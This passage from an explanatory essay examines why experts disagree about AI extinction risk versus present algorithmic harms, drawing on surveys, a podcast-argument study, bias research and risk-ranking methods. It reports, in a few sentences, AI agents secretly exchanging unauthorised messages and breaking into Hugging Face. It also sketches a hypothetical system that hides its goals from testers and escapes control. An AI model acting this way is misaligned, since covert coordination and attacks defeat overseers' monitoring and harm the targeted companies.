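Field concludes that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The survey's roughly ten safety researchers, who were unusually knowledgeable and unusually worried, may have produced much of the correlation.

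If ignorance were the main cause of disagreement, information should change people's minds. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect on beliefs. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A longer introduction did affect a different audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and 89 people answered both times.

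The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, although most people did not change their answer and the mean rose by only six percentage points. The effect depended on how much people already knew:

| Previous knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
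| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that unfamiliarity keeps people from worrying. Before the talk, people who knew little gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot, and afterwards they were the more worried group. The talk was mostly a case for alarm, given by one of the study's co-authors, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. A sceptic might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction, but nobody seems to have tried this.

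Together, the Harvard results and the adversarial collaboration suggest that information changes newcomers' minds much more than the minds of people who have already thought about the question. Unfamiliarity might therefore explain why some machine-learning researchers have no firm view, but it can't explain why Rosenberg's participants still disagreed after two months.

Researchers who focus on catastrophic risks may also have gaps in their knowledge. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew slightly less than others about some standard machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could argue that they would worry less if they better understood how today's systems work. Field's data would support that argument about as well as they support the opposite one, that less worried researchers would worry more if they knew more about AI safety.

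### Who answers the surveys

Self-selection probably explains much of the difference between surveys. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and its median estimate before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Some of the difference also comes from the instructions. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and anyone who expects regulation would consider that scenario more dangerous than the likely one.

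The same problem affects surveys of professionals, though less obviously. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded. In the Delphi study, 20% of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. If 20% of all AI researchers were very worried about catastrophe, and worried researchers were three times as likely to answer a survey about it, they would make up 43% of the respondents.

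Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more concerned than most. Letting people rate only their own fields could add to this, since someone who has spent years studying a danger probably thinks it matters. But that would apply to discrimination as much as to weapons, so it could have raised all 24 estimates without changing their order much. This is a reason to trust the study's ranking more than its percentages.

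People choose jobs partly by what worries them, so those who build AI may be unusually optimistic about it. Kestin and Soares point out that this could make AI researchers' estimates of the risk too low. Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title by answering questions on which it is usually accurate to assume that little will change, and that habit could mislead them if AI causes an abrupt change.

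Selection can explain why one group's average estimate is higher than another's, but not why any particular person holds their view. A researcher who joined a safety organisation out of fear must have had some reason to be afraid before joining.

### Different beliefs about cause and effect

Field's results also support a third explanation, that experts have different ideas of what advanced AI will be like. Participants who saw it as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an independent agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. Participants who thought nobody should ever build artificial general intelligence mostly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off, rating it 1.8 out of 5 on average. Those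 who wanted artificial general intelligence soon rated the same idea 3.4.

Someone who knows all the safety literature can still reach a low or high estimate, depending on which of these pictures they accept. But the correlations don't show that the picture comes first. A person who wants AI quickly may believe it can be switched off because that belief is convenient.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in what people say in public. They used several language models to analyse interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. The models identified 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind each one, then sorted the premises into five types:

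- facts about the present
- forecasts
- claims about cause and effect
- definitions
- judgements about what is good or bad

Facts made up 40.9% of all premises, causal claims 28.4%, and the other three types together about 31%. Optimists and pessimists used a similar mix when discussing the same topic, which is weak evidence against the idea that pessimists rely on feelings or values while optimists rely on facts.

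These percentages describe what people used to support their conclusions, which is not necessarily what they disagreed about. To find the disagreements, Koçak and colleagues compared each optimistic argument on a topic with each pessimistic one:

| Topic | Pairs of arguments compared | Pairs whose conclusions conflicted | Main sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% | Causal claims and forecasts |
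| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% | Causal claims and forecasts |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% | Values and definitions play a much larger part |

On all three topics, opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On jobs and relationships, their optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were usually compatible. One guest might say that AI will create new occupations and another that it will put drivers out of work, and both could be right. On existential risk, their conclusions usually contradicted each other.

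LeCun and Yampolskiy differ mainly over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and countermeasures to keep up. In his view, an AI system trying to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, because complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug, and one failure could be final.

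Beliefs of this kind can survive a lot of new evidence. Someone who shares LeCun's view can point out that OpenAI stopped its agents after the break-in at Hugging Face and has since improved its monitoring. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's can reply, also accurately, that the agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages for weeks and that a more capable system might not have been stoppable.

The podcast study has several weaknesses. Its speakers were all guests of one interviewer, and a person who repeats an argument in several forms counts several times in the comparisons. Language models also had to fill in much of the reasoning, since 76% of conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left value premises unstated most often (42.5%, against 9.1% for factual premises), so disagreements about values would have been the easiest to miss. Koçak and colleagues had two people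 check the results for thirty speakers. They also note that the adversarial collaboration used a completely different method and still traced the disagreement mostly to causal beliefs and forecasts. This agreement between the two studies makes their conclusion about existential risk more credible.

Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists on each topic, but not people who put extinction first with people who put discrimination first, so their comparison does not settle the dispute over priorities. Those two groups could agree on every probability and still disagree about values, such as whether harm to people with little power deserves extra weight, or whether dread should count. Researchers could test this by asking people on each side what they would fund if the other side's estimates were correct. Anyone whose answer stayed the same would be disagreeing about values, so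 better forecasts would not change their mind.

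## Errors each side is prone to

People with reasonable forecasts and values can still combine them badly. Expected harm depends on both how large a harm is and how likely it is. People who fear an AI catastrophe may give too little thought to how unlikely it is, while people who put present harms first may give too little thought to how many people a catastrophe would kill.

Psychologists have studied both errors, mostly by asking students about electric shocks, medicines and small sums of money. Applying their results to people who argue about AI is an inference, except in the few studies where participants judged AI itself.

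### Fear and probability

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) distinguishes it from availability. Someone who relies on availability estimates how likely a plane crash is by recalling past crashes, while someone who neglects probability pictures the crash without considering how likely it is.

Sunstein's main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

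Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, tried a more realistic question. They asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some students also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". These are the average answers:

| Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
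|---|---|---|
| Plain | $59 (19 students) | $241 (20 students) |
| Gruesome | $212 (15 students) | $250 (13 students) |

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) wrote that payments for the vividly described cancer "did not vary" with the risk. That conclusion is too strong, because groups of 15 and 13 students are too small to rule out a moderate difference. When Sunstein ran the experiment earlier with 83 students in Chicago, a tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and 81% with the gruesome one, and the difference between those increases was not statistically significant.

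The theory has also failed one large test. FORRT's replication database entry, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists only one attempt to repeat Rottenstreich and Hsee's work. In the original, 70% of participants preferred a 1% chance of a kiss from a film star to a 1% chance of $50, but only 35% preferred the kiss when both were certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. It did not repeat the shock experiment, so the failure is weaker evidence about fear than about pleasant emotions.

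Choices between medicines provide better evidence that fear matters. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, such as one with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia. They also made the same choices with each side effect replaced by a loss of the amount they had said they would pay to avoid it. On average, they reversed their choice between the two versions in 46% of the pairs.

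The researchers compared two rules that might explain each student's choices: weighing every loss by its probability, or ignoring probability and picking the option with the less bad outcome. The second rule was the best fit for 45% of students when they chose between drugs, but only 5% when they chose between sums of money. In a later study with 96 students, the figures were 76% and 21%.

These students still looked at the probabilities. In the later study, they had to click to reveal each piece of information, and for each pair of drugs they clicked on probabilities an average of 4.0 times and on outcomes 4.5 times. A model in which people distort probabilities explained the drug choices about as well as one in which people ignore them. Philips, Pachur and colleagues, in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, found the same gap among 153 students, and rushing them did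 not widen it. So having plenty of time to think may not protect AI researchers from the error.

Even when calm, people often ignore differences in probability between very small risks. Sunstein describes a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, so they had nothing to compare it with.

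People's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median answer from college graduates was 2% by 2100. When people from the same sample later saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to fill in "1 in X", the median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Percentages may push answers up and examples of rare events may push them down, so neither figure reliably measures what the public believes. Experts who already have firm views might be less affected.

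In a 2023 interview, Max Tegmark said that after extinction other issues "cease to even matter". Probability neglect would sound like this in an argument about AI. He compared outcomes without mentioning probability, though one interview answer is little evidence of how he weighs risks.

A small probability of a huge loss can deserve top priority. A 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction and a 1-in-1,000 chance both imply a huge number of expected deaths, so someone who gives extinction priority in both cases may not be neglecting probability. Giving it the same priority at 1 in 10 billion would be an error, because that chance implies less than one expected death.

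Many people on this side also think the probability is far from small, so even if they are wrong, they are not ignoring the probability. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Field cites a large survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

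Sunstein also accepts that when nobody can assign probabilities, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule helps the catastrophe-focused side less than it seems to, because slowing AI could also have terrible outcomes, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped.

Outrage can have the same effect as fear, which makes the present-harms side vulnerable too. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues in which people found a risk from nuclear waste much more threatening than an identical risk from radon. The difference in source had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Similarly, a wrongful refusal by a government algorithm might cause more alarm than the same mistake by a clerk. Some of that reaction could be a reasonable objection to having a risk imposed.

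### When detail makes a story convincing

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a fictional former student activist. In their experiment, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

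One objection is that people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes a passage that answers this with another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. In it, 86 people each ranked five statements, only one of which was either of the two descriptions. The feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 was the most likely. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, later found that clearer wording did not remove the effect where it occurred, but they found no effect for a character called James.

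Suppose someone tells a story about AI in which the following things happen. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

- A company builds a system with goals of its own (60%).
- The system hides them during testing (50%).
- It escapes the company's control (40%).
- Nobody manages to stop it (30%).
- It kills everyone (20%).

The probability of the whole story is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.7%. If the storyteller adds that the system uses an engineered virus, and there is a 30% chance that it would choose that method, the probability falls to about 0.2%. Yet the story with the virus may well convince more people.

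The Linda experiments used descriptions of people, so we can only infer that readers of AI scenarios make the same mistake. If they do, the mistake also affects how they judge critics' stories. For example, the claim that executives warn of extinction to raise share prices, win favourable rules and distract people from lawsuits is less likely than the claim that they do it for any one of those reasons.

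A low probability for one route to extinction doesn't make extinction unlikely, because there could be many routes. Ten independent routes with a 0.7% chance each would give a total of about 7%. People who multiply the probabilities of the steps in a scenario can also get too low an estimate if they forget that the steps are connected. A system clever enough to hide its goals from testers is probably also better than most at escaping. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work appears in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, used a model of this kind and reached a final estimate above 10%. Reviewers who used the same model reached different probabilities, so breaking a scenario into steps doesn't settle how likely it is, but it does help people find the step they disagree about.

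### Harms without a dramatic case

People who concentrate on catastrophe may also overlook harms that are large in total but small or invisible in each case. Sunstein argues that people tend to sort situations into safe and unsafe, and treat small risks as zero. In one study he cites, people learned that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1 in 80.

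One person can sensibly ignore a 1-in-500,000 risk. But Sunstein points out that a regulator should not ignore it when 200 million people face it, since it would be expected to harm 400 of them. Similarly, a benefits system that wrongly refused one claim in 1,000 would look accurate to most people who used it. If it handled 20 million claims, it would wrongly refuse 20,000, perhaps none of which a newspaper would report.

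The claim that researchers who focus on catastrophe make this mistake is an inference. Companies' safety frameworks mostly leave out discrimination, which would fit the claim, but their writers may assume that another team or an existing law covers it. Researchers can also know all about the 20,000 refusals and still put extinction first because they think its expected harm is far greater. They would be making an error only if learning about the refusals should have changed their ranking.

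### Ignoring how many people are affected

Scope neglect means placing almost the same value on preventing a harm whether it strikes few people or very many. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter recounts the best-known experiment, in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to picture one exhausted bird and decide what to pay based on that image.

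Economists have since run many similar surveys, with mixed results. People will often pay more to prevent a larger harm, but seldom in proportion. In a study of serious injuries that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large (12 in 100,000 rather than 4 in 100,000).

One likely cause is that a number is hard to judge on its own, so people compare it with others in the same category. In one experiment, people imagined a leaving present from a friend, either a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost up to $50 or a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost up to $500. They thought the friend who gave the scarf was more generous. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,646 people and updated prices. People rated the friend's generosity at 5.5 for the scarf and 4.6 for the coat, on a scale from 0 to 6, a slightly larger effect than in the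 original.

The 26,000 parents wrongly accused in the Dutch affair are an enormous number for a software scandal. Someone who mainly compares that number with those from other such scandals may never compare it with the 8 billion people extinction would kill. The public may do the same, which could explain why participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study rated immediate and existential harms as roughly equal in impact, unless the participants had something less final than extinction in mind.

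People who put present harms first can have good reasons for not counting victims this way. A court doesn't refuse to hear one family's claim because a larger group might suffer later, and a government arguably has a special duty to repair harm it has caused. Counting victims can also support their view. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, it would amount to eight expected deaths, and the Dutch affair would look like the larger problem.

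The catastrophe-focused side can neglect scope as well. A person who reacts the same way to an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people and one that kills everyone has overlooked an 800,000-fold difference in deaths.

### Taking the lack of precedent as evidence of safety

AI has never caused a mass-death event, and people may treat this as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Zeckhauser and Sunstein use the term "unavailability bias" for the tendency to do too little about a risk when no relevant events come to mind. This pattern fits insurance experiments in which people pay little or nothing to insure against a risk below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss above it.

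A short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the yearly risk. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. If AI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 41% chance of four years without one. With a yearly chance of 1%, the figure would be 96%. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by only about 2.3 to 1, and it is almost no help in choosing between 1% and one in a million. It also comes from weaker systems than the ones companies are building now.

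Even a longer record would contain no precedent for human extinction, however dangerous the past had been, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

Until this year, a sceptic could truthfully say that no AI agents had escaped a test and attacked another company. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that this record was weak evidence of what agents would do next. Sceptics of extinction are not necessarily making the same error, since many of them argue from how slowly organisations adopt technology or how quickly people would respond to a failure.

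Caution about claims without a track record can also be sound, since no government could afford to act on every prediction of an unprecedented disaster. But it is more reasonable to ask whether the forecasters have been accurate before than whether such a disaster has happened before. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, and that the experts' probabilities may therefore be less well calibrated.

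### Dismissing a scenario because it resembles fiction

In 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter warned against science fiction "dressed up as science". This can be a fair criticism of a badly supported claim, but it is an error to reject a claim because it resembles science fiction.

Resemblance to fiction is evidence against a scenario only if false scenarios are more likely than true ones to appear in fiction. Novelists wrote about atomic bombs and journeys to the Moon before either was possible, and they also wrote about time machines. They have imagined so many kinds of future that a true forecast about AI would probably resemble some novel too. In 2023, a report that hundreds of AI agents had secretly exchanged messages and attacked a company would have sounded like the plot of a film.

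This charge has weaker experimental support than the others. It is an inference from the more general finding that people judge probability by resemblance, as in the Linda problem. A critic who mentions *The Terminator* may also be using the film as shorthand for other reasons for doubt.

Scenarios that resemble films deserve suspicion because writers choose events that make a good story, such as a single villain, a sudden betrayal and a fast ending. If a forecast has all of these features, its author may have chosen them for the same reason. The right response is to check whether the argument still works without them. A slow loss of control to many ordinary systems isn't less likely just because it would make a duller film.

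### Seeing bias only in other people

People on both sides have used psychology mainly to explain their opponents' mistakes. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called the general tendency the bias blind spot. People in their surveys rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American or their own classmates. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how bias could have affected them. Later studies have found the same effect.

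Among the best-replicated effects in Klein and colleagues' project is people's tendency to overestimate how many others would make the same choice as they did. Participants read about a situation in a supermarket and chose between two responses. Those who chose the first expected 69% of people to choose it, while those who chose the second expected only 43% to choose the first. An AI researcher who similarly assumes that most sensible people share their priorities may look for a special explanation when someone doesn't, and bias is an obvious one.

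The second effect concerns what people infer from someone else's words. Participants read an essay about the death penalty and learned that the writer had been told which side to argue. They still took the essay as a sign of the writer's real opinion. On a scale from 1 to 15, their ratings averaged 11.0 for writers told to support the death penalty and 4.5 for those told to oppose it. A critic might make the same mistake by concluding that a safety researcher who publishes only on extinction doesn't care about discrimination, when the researcher's employer may have hired them to work on extinction.

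Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, makes such disagreements harder to resolve. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students the same two studies on the death penalty, which had opposite findings. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and both said their views had become stronger. Later researchers have replicated the biased ratings more reliably than the strengthening of views.

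Each side can read this year's incidents as support for its own view. Someone who fears loss of control can treat the Hugging Face break-in as an early example of it, while someone who blames corporate negligence can point to the missing safeguards. Both descriptions are accurate, so the difference is poor evidence of bias on either side. Confirmation bias could have contributed to the lack of agreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, although the paper attributes most of it to other causes.

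It can be rational to examine unwelcome evidence more closely. A doctor who has read 50 good studies showing that a drug works should look hard for mistakes in the first study that finds it doesn't. The same is true of AI if a person's earlier view rests on good evidence, but this applies much less if the view rests on what their colleagues think.

People can also favour the more alarming evidence, even when it doesn't suit them. Sunstein describes an experiment by Kip Viscusi in which participants who received conflicting information about a danger from government and industry gave more weight to whichever source described the higher risk. A newcomer who hears one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 99% and another put it below 1% might likewise lean towards the first.

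Some people in the AI dispute look for problems on their own side. Kestin and Soares warn that social pressure may have raised their Harvard audience's estimates, even though the answers were anonymous. Narayanan publicly dropped the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. An accusation of bias can also be correct when the accuser is biased.

### Ignoring how much can be done

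Both sides can rank problems without asking how much difference extra work would make. Someone focused on catastrophe might choose the largest problem even if nobody knows how to reduce it. Someone focused on present harms might choose the best-documented problem even if the remedy is known and officials refuse to use it, as British police chiefs did with face recognition.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein use the term "action bias" for the tendency to act against a frightening risk whether or not the action helps. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which almost certainly increased their overall risk of dying. Officials have an extra reason to act because they can claim credit. A government could similarly pass an AI law that reassures voters but prevents neither extinction nor discrimination.

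People also judge an improvement more by its proportion than by its size. Klein and colleagues asked 7,228 people whether they would travel to another shop to save a fixed amount. For a cheap item, 49% said they would, compared with 32% for an expensive one. The difference was clear, though smaller than in the original experiment. Sunstein writes that people pay much more to remove the last part of a risk than to reduce a larger risk by the same amount.

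Both effects could favour present harms. Reducing an algorithm's measured bias by 84% sounds much better than cutting the chance of extinction from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, although the second would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. A donor who prefers the first may be reacting to the percentage, or may reasonably want evidence that the money worked, since nobody can measure a reduction in the chance of extinction.

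There is also a case for ranking problems by size. A problem's size limits how much good anyone can do by solving it, so a large problem that nobody understands can deserve some money just to find out whether progress is possible.

### How the two sides' errors compare

The errors differ in how well experiments support them and in whether there is evidence from people judging AI:

| Error | Side most exposed | Support from experiments | Evidence about AI |
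|---|---|---|---|
| Probability neglect | Catastrophe-focused | Fairly good for frightening outcomes, poor for pleasant ones | Indirect: the public's estimates of extinction change with the question |
| Conjunction fallacy | Catastrophe-focused | Good, but depends on the description | Inferred |
| Overlooking scattered harms | Catastrophe-focused | Moderate | Inferred |
| Scope neglect | Present-harms | Good that people respond too little to scale | Indirect: the public rates both kinds of harm as similar in impact |
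| Precedent error | Present-harms | Moderate, mainly from insurance | Inferred |
| Dismissal as fiction | Present-harms | Weak | Inferred |
| Bias blind spot | Both | Good | Inferred |
| Confirmation bias | Both | Good for how people rate evidence | Inferred |
| Ignoring how much can be done | Both | Indirect | Inferred |

The experiments give neither side much advantage. Nearly all participants were students or members of the public, and people who work on AI risk have thought about these probabilities and numbers for far longer.

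Scope neglect is easier to correct than probability neglect. The two sides can look up how many people are alive and how many parents the Dutch authorities wrongly accused, and they will accept the same figures. They have no agreed figure for the probability of extinction. Someone who realises they have been ignoring that probability still has to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of thousands, and may choose the one that leaves their priorities unchanged.

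## A procedure for comparing the two kinds of risk

Telling people about a bias may do little to remove it, as the Oregon experiments on causes of death suggested. People who want to compare AI risks fairly therefore need a procedure that makes the errors harder to make. Psychologists have tested some techniques that could help, and American government agencies have ranked very different risks against each other since the 1980s.

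### What reduces bias

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Roy-Stang and Davies collected remedies for about 20 biases that could affect decisions about AI. Most of the experiments they cite come from other fields, and they call for tests on people who make decisions about AI.

One of the biases is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. If someone begins a meeting by putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%, later estimates will probably drift towards 20%. Knowing about anchors doesn't help. In one experiment, people were less affected when they "considered the opposite" by writing down several reasons why the anchor had nothing to do with the right answer. Paying people for accuracy also reduced anchoring in forecasts.

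Paying people for correct answers and letting them consult others both reduce the conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed stories seem too likely. In a repeat of the Linda experiment, 58% of participants made the mistake, compared with 33% of those offered a small incentive to answer correctly. The rate was 34% when people could consult one other participant, no better than with incentives alone, and 17% when they could consult two. A forecasting team could easily do the same by having three people check each scenario together.

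Overconfidence is harder to correct. Roy-Stang and Davies describe people who were 98% sure that a range contained the right answer, when such ranges might contain it only 68% of the time. Explanations and feedback on earlier mistakes improved people's ranges, but they were still far from accurate.

Roy-Stang and Davies also recommend that people form their own judgements before they hear anyone else's. Ten opinions formed separately provide much more information than ten from people who have already listened to each other. This is sensible advice, but they say that such processes still need testing. They cite a study of financial decisions in which warning people about following the herd had no effect.

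General training to reduce cognitive biases has a small effect on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Combining results from 41 studies, the researchers estimated that training improved students' performance by 0.26 standard deviations, which means the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every study had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its results, and it is uncertain whether the students avoided the same mistakes outside the classroom.

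Some experiments have found larger effects from debiasing training. *Debiasing Decisions* reports medium to large effects from a single computer game or video. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* describes a field experiment that gave people a business problem about whether to enter a car race. Those who had been trained chose the better solution more often and came up with fewer arguments for the worse one.

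The best evidence about people who compare risks for a living comes from *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 71 analysts, more than half of those who assess national risks for one European government, and 118 master's students. The training took 40 minutes and included the same car-race problem, based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups were less prone to confirmation bias afterwards, but even the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions on average. Everyone took the training, so the study can't show how much people would have improved just by answering similar questions twice.

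Heerma van Voss and colleagues also asked participants how biased they were compared with other people. Their answers were unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed. A panel comparing AI risks therefore can't identify its most objective members by asking them how biased they are.

Forty minutes of training is cheap enough to be worth trying, but a panel would be unwise to depend on it.

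### What the EPA learned from ranking 31 problems

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems. Sunstein used their comparison to show that the public worried too little about radon. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) explains how they did it. Morgenstern directed the agency's policy office and wanted other agencies to copy the exercise, but is frank about its problems.

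Four groups worked for about nine months. One ranked the problems by cancer risk, one by other health risks, one by damage to ecosystems and one by "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and poor visibility. They never combined the four rankings. No problem ranked near the top of all four or near the bottom of all four. Global warming, for example, ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but low for both kinds of health risk. The staff could not say which problem was biggest without first choosing a kind of harm, and the same is probably true of AI.

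The groups had much less data than they expected. For toxic air pollution, they had good information on about 30 chemicals, out of hundreds or thousands that might be dangerous. Those 30 could have been a small part of the problem, or the worst chemicals, which the agency had sensibly studied first. Anyone estimating the total harm from biased algorithms has to make a similar guess about the cases that journalists and auditors have missed.

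Some problems looked small because the agency was already spending heavily to control them. Industrial water pollution was one, and cutting that spending could have made it a large problem again. Similarly, a low estimate of the risk that someone will use AI to build a weapon may assume that companies keep their current safeguards.

The biggest omission was that the staff ranked problems by size without asking how far anyone could reduce them. They did this deliberately, partly to keep the work manageable and partly to make it less threatening to the people taking part. Three years later, the agency's scientific advisers reviewed the exercise in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990). Their first recommendation was to set priorities by "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". Morgenstern had suspected that the first actions against a large, neglected problem would usually be good value, but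 had no analysis to prove it.

Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* (2001) reports that the ranking did not immediately change the agency's spending or the public's views. But regional offices, states and towns copied the idea, and by 2001 they had completed more than 40 similar projects. No two projects used exactly the same list of problems. For instance, the EPA had divided outdoor air pollution into three problems, while Vermont treated it as one.

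How a panel groups risks can change their ranking even if no one has learned anything new about them. If the panel lists "AI misuse" as one item but splits discrimination into hiring, lending and policing, each kind of discrimination will look smaller than it would if the three were listed together.

### The Carnegie Mellon method

Florig, Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere designed a more careful procedure to fix two weaknesses of earlier exercises (*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, 2001). The descriptions of risks had varied too much to compare easily, and nobody had checked whether another group would produce the same ranking.

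Participants first read summaries of the risks, all in the same format, covering qualities such as expected deaths, the worst plausible event, how well scientists understand the risk and whether people can control their exposure. Participants rank the risks privately. They then say how much each quality matters to them, and the organisers calculate the ranking that those answers imply. After comparing the two rankings, participants discuss the risks in a group and rank them privately again, free to disagree with the group.

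When the two rankings differ, people learn something about their own judgement that they would not have learned from a warning about dread. Suppose someone says that expected deaths matter most but ranks a rare, frightening risk above one that kills more people. They may have overlooked a number, or they may care about something they forgot to mention.

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to pupils at a fictional school. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent. Different people and groups also ranked the risks similarly, even when they disagreed about which qualities mattered most. Consistency and agreement were both lower for a set of risks that Morgan and colleagues call high-variance, and the same might well be true of AI risks.

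Later work is also encouraging. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* found that the method worked about as well in China, and that participants agreed more as the exercise went on. *Examining the effectiveness of risk elicitations* (Lundberg and Willis, 2019) compared the method's results for terrorism and natural disasters with those of a national survey, and found that the method produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes a version that the US Department of Homeland Security has used for threats as different as terrorism and invasive species.

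But agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because a mistake in the summaries could mislead everyone in the same direction. A ranking also doesn't show whether the first risk is twice or a thousand times as large as the second, which anyone dividing up a budget needs to know.

### Six steps

A panel comparing catastrophic AI risk with present-day algorithmic harm could combine these ideas as follows:

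1. Define each harm, whom it affects and the period in question.
2. Ask every member to list the risks privately before anyone discusses them, then merge the lists.
3. Have members make private estimates and write down their reasons, including the best reasons why they might be wrong. They can then read each other's reasons and revise.
4. Estimate probability, size and reducibility separately.
5. State openly how much extra weight any harm deserves, and why.
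6. Find out what would reverse the ranking.

Clear definitions avoid the problem with the Delphi study, which put extinction and an expensive cyberattack in the same category. The period matters because a 5% chance within five years is much more urgent than a 5% chance by 2100.

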